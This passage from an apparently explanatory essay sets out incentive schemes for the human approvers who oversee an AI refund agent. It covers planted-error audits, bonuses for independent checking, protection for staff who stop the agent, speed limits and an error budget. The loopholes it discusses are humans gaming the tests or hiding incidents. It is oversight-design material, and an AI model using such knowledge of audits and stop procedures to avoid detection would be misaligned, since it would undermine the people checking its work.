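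The other loophole is recognising the tests. If planted errors look different from real ones, an approver can collect $40 for each and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of planted errors, which a company can mix. Previously corrected real mistakes look natural but may be scarce. A company can create as many errors as it wants by altering correct proposals, but these may not resemble the agent's own mistakes.

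The refund desk would soon run short of real errors to plant. An agent that makes one error in a thousand would produce fewer than two among 1,800 monthly approvals, while the auditor needs 20 new ones a month even if all three approvers see the same set. Most planted errors would therefore have to be altered proposals. The auditor could copy the patterns of old mistakes, such as a neighbouring order number or a refund that ignores a discount, and ask a colleague to try to tell the altered proposals from real cases before using them.

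### What happened when people were paid to think for themselves

There is some experimental evidence on bonuses of this kind. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) begin *When Thinking Pays Off* with a calculation that explains why sensible people accept bad advice. Suppose a correct answer earns $1, a wrong one costs $1, and working out an answer takes 20 cents' worth of effort. A person does better by accepting the AI's answer even if the AI is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. A bonus for correct independent answers can cancel this effect if it equals the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right.

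In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving an image themselves, but only when the AI had low confidence.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
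|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed behaviour a great deal. Some people who gave the AI's answer had reached the same conclusion themselves, but others wrote that they had chosen to "solve" images just to collect the bonus. The effect on accuracy is much less certain. With 60 people in each group, a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance, although it was highly significant in the paper's weighted tests. The targeted bonus seemed to help most on images where people were better than the AI, with accuracy rising from 50% to 57%, but it also increased mental effort and slowed people down.

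Both bonuses made people less willing to accept the AI's answer, even on images where the AI was more accurate than people. On those images, outright acceptance fell from 73% to 52% with the targeted bonus and to 30% with the other. Accuracy did not fall, perhaps because many people copied the AI's answer anyway. At a refund desk, the same distrust could lead to needless requests for evidence and longer waits.

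A retailer that pays approvers to work out their own refund figure should therefore hide the agent's figure until they have entered theirs. In the experiment, people saw the AI's answer before they decided whether to solve the image. The retailer should also concentrate any bonus on refunds that the agent often gets wrong, such as those for damaged furniture. Approvers may know that furniture refunds pay more, but must not know which of them are tests.

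### Executive pay and security at Microsoft

Microsoft offers a precedent for tying senior pay to safety. Security determined 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus for the year to June 2025, according to the company's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025). Financial results determined 70%, and the rest depended on one category for products and customers and another for culture. The independent directors gave Nadella 140% for security, out of a possible 200%.

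The amounts are small compared with the rest of the package. Nadella's target bonus was $7.5 million, and the security score was worth about $1.05 million, or 1.1% of his total pay of $96.5 million. A perfect score would have added $450,000. Most of the package was stock, and the three-year performance awards depended on revenue growth and on Microsoft's share price relative to those of other large companies.

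Microsoft's reasons for the 140% also show how hard it is to score safety. The company cited a security programme that used the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, progress on all of the programme's goals, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. These are mostly efforts and milestones. The company did not score Nadella on a published count of breaches or on how quickly it fixed serious flaws. However, executives who lose money over each disclosed breach may disclose fewer of them.

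Microsoft can also recover incentive pay from an executive who committed, knew about or ignored a significant legal or compliance violation. This policy may discourage misconduct, but it might not cover a security failure that breaks no law or company rule.

There seems to be no evidence on whether linking pay to security has made Microsoft more secure, and the security programme might have been just as large without the link. Financial results still affect the bonus. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella's latest package fell by about 6% to $90.6 million, and that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue helped reduce the cash part.

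A 10% weight would probably be too weak for the retailer's head of customer service. It would put only $2,000 of a $20,000 annual bonus at stake, which the manager could easily recover by pushing the agent past its safe speed. The retailer could instead make the whole bonus conditional on things the manager controls, such as keeping the protected hours, staying within the speed limit and letting the auditor's tests go ahead. It should not make the bonus conditional on an absence of incidents, because the manager could then keep the $20,000 by hiding one.

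### Making it safe to stop the agent

The authority to stop an agent is also part of the reward system, because people will not use it if they lose money or a promotion for doing so. The retailer should judge a stop by what the employee could see at the time, before anyone knows how it turned out. A clerk who stops the agent over four refunds to one bank account has acted reasonably even if it turns out that a family shares the account.

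Time lost when a clerk stops the agent should not count against anyone's target. At 900 actions a day, stopping for an hour delays about 110 actions, and the agent can usually make those up the same day without exceeding either speed limit. If a chart shows the lost hour next to the clerk's name, the next clerk will hesitate to stop the agent.

People who report near misses, including their own, deserve credit too. A cash payment for each report would attract trivial or invented ones, so it is better for managers to thank the person, fix the problem and count useful reports in favour of promotion. Telukunta and colleagues borrow the related idea of an alarm channel from the management theorist Stafford Beer. The channel bypasses the management hierarchy, so alarms reach whoever is accountable unfiltered. At the retailer, staff could report directly to the auditor and the finance director.

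Older industries have used similar protections for decades. Assembly workers at Toyota can pull a cord to call a team leader when they notice a defect, and the line stops only if the two can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

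These examples show that large organisations can protect people who interrupt work or admit errors, but they don't show how much safer that protection makes the organisations. Toyota's cord is one part of a production system, so the cord alone doesn't explain the quality of the cars. Voluntary reports reveal hazards but not how common they are, because the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to send them. The refund desk also has to reverse Toyota's order. The clerk should stop the agent first and discuss the problem afterwards, because the agent can make several more payments while a team leader walks over.

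Protecting staff's pay when they stop the agent creates a small risk that someone will stop it to get a rest. A manager can treat repeated stops with no stated reason as a conduct issue, without changing pay.

### Training before higher targets

Koch and Wellbrock propose that companies give employees training time before setting new productivity expectations. They also want employees to have the right to see what an agent did, override it and escalate, and they oppose using agents to secretly monitor performance. They have not tested these commitments, but the one about training is easy to justify with the retailer's figures.

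Suppose the agent gains the power to issue store credit, and managers expect its output to rise from 900 actions a day to 1,100. Each approver needs a day's training. With one away, the safe limit drops from 1,180 actions to 785, below even the old target. If the target isn't lowered, the team can meet it only by skipping the training or rushing the reviews. The retailer should set a target of 785 for the training days and raise it to 1,100 only after all three approvers have passed their test.

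Koch and Wellbrock also propose that the company put productivity gains into things like service, training and lighter workloads. For the refund team, that could mean using the money the agent saves to pay a fourth reviewer during busy periods.

### A complete scheme for the refund team

The scheme below covers three approvers and the monitor, and its amounts are illustrative. It adds a modest reward to flat pay. The reward goes to the team because individual bonuses would require the auditor to give managers each person's test results.

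| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Salary | Fixed, with three and a half protected hours of review a day for each approver |
| Speed | Output above the day's safe limit counts as zero; the limit is normally 1,180 actions |
| Service payment | $300 each a quarter if the team decides 95% of requests within one working day, leaving out delays caused by the speed limit, a stop or training |
| Oversight payment | $15 each for every planted error the team catches beyond 120 out of 180, up to $600 each a quarter |
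| Pass mark for both payments | At least 135 catches, and no more than 10 sound refunds wrongly refused among the 360 that the auditor re-reviews |
| Agent owner's bonus | Rises with output up to the safe limit; the owner receives nothing if the team misses the pass mark or the owner cuts protected hours |
| Never counted | Override rate, review time, number of stops, number of reported mistakes |

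A catch counts only if the approver names the record that exposes the error. A team that catches 85% of planted errors on average will almost never miss the target of 135 catches through bad luck, while a team that catches 70% has about an 8% chance of reaching it. The 135th catch is worth up to $525 a person because it triggers both payments, but a careful team should finish well above the target, where each extra catch adds only $15 a person. The auditor should vary the number of tests from month to month so that approvers can't tell when they have seen the last one.

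The $15 is less than the $25 a catch that the formula gives as the minimum for a purely selfish approver, with 20 planted errors among 600 cases. The scheme relies on conscience and protected time to make up the difference. Paying all four people $25 for each catch would close the gap, but it would cost the retailer $100 a catch, $75 of which would go to colleagues who had not made it.

At most, the team payments cost $3,600 a quarter. One quarter might go as follows.

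**A quiet month.** Demand falls from 900 to 700 actions a day. The approvers lose nothing under the scheme, whereas a bonus for closed cases would have shrunk by more than a fifth and might have tempted them to close doubtful cases. Review takes a little over six of the team's ten and a half hours, so the approvers use some of the spare time to work out refunds by hand. The head of customer service suggests moving one approver to another team. The auditor points out that two approvers could handle 785 actions a day, enough for this month but too few for a normal one. The team catches 53 of its 60 planted errors.

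After a sale, demand rises to 1,500 actions a day for two weeks. The owner gains nothing by exceeding the limit, so looks for a fourth qualified reviewer, which would raise the limit to 1,570, but finds one only for the second week. During the first week, 320 actions a day wait, and by Friday the backlog is 1,600. The retailer tells customers who join the queue that evening that they will wait about a day longer than usual. The delays do not affect the service payment. The approvers are tired by the end of the month and catch 46 of 60.

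An approver reviewing a $450 refund notices that the agent has paid the same customer $120 twice that morning, and stops the agent. The monitor finds 20 duplicate payments. Another approver then realises that they approved a $900 duplicate before lunch and reports it, and the bank recalls the money. Under a monthly no-failure bonus, that approver would have lost $1,120 for reporting the mistake. Under this scheme, both approvers keep their full share, and would do so even if the two $120 payments had turned out to be legitimate because the customer had two broken machines.

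The agent had already used 30 of its 90 permitted errors that month, and the duplicates bring the total to 50. Under the error budget, it may now pay only up to $100 without approval. More cases therefore need human review, which lowers the safe limit to 685 actions a day, and the owner's bonus counts output only up to that limit. A fourth reviewer would raise the limit to about 910, so the owner has a reason to add one rather than ask the other three to hurry. The team catches 52 of 60 planted errors.

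Over the quarter, the team caught 151 of 180, and the auditor found six refunds that were wrongly refused. Each person receives $465 for oversight and $300 for service.

### Appeals and the three-month review

An approver should have ten working days to challenge a result. Good grounds include a planted error whose evidence was not on the screen, an ambiguous returns policy, and a manager's view that a stop was unreasonable. Two people should decide the appeal within another ten days, one from finance who did not plant the error and one whom the approvers choose. If they can't agree, the approver wins. The disputed test then no longer counts toward the catches or the total, and the pass mark falls in proportion.

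Ideally the auditor runs the tests for one quarter before payments begin, so that the review has a baseline. With 180 planted errors per quarter, a change in the catch rate of less than about eight percentage points could be chance. The review should also look at customers' waiting times, refunds wrongly refused, the cost of the payments, and the hours staff spend correcting the agent's work. Koch and Wellbrock warn that this correction time can make productivity gains misleading.

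A fall in the number of stops should be discussed with staff before it is treated as good news. The agent may have improved, or staff may be reluctant to stop it because a manager complained about the last stop. If waiting times grow while demand stays within the limit, approvers may be checking too cautiously, and the owner can look at which refunds take longest.

If the team still misses many errors despite having enough time and a clear screen, the retailer could try an individual bonus of $25 for each error caught, for one quarter. It would have to ask the approvers first, because the payments would show payroll how each of them performed. From the first week, the auditor should watch for a rise in wrongly refused refunds and end the trial early if one appears.
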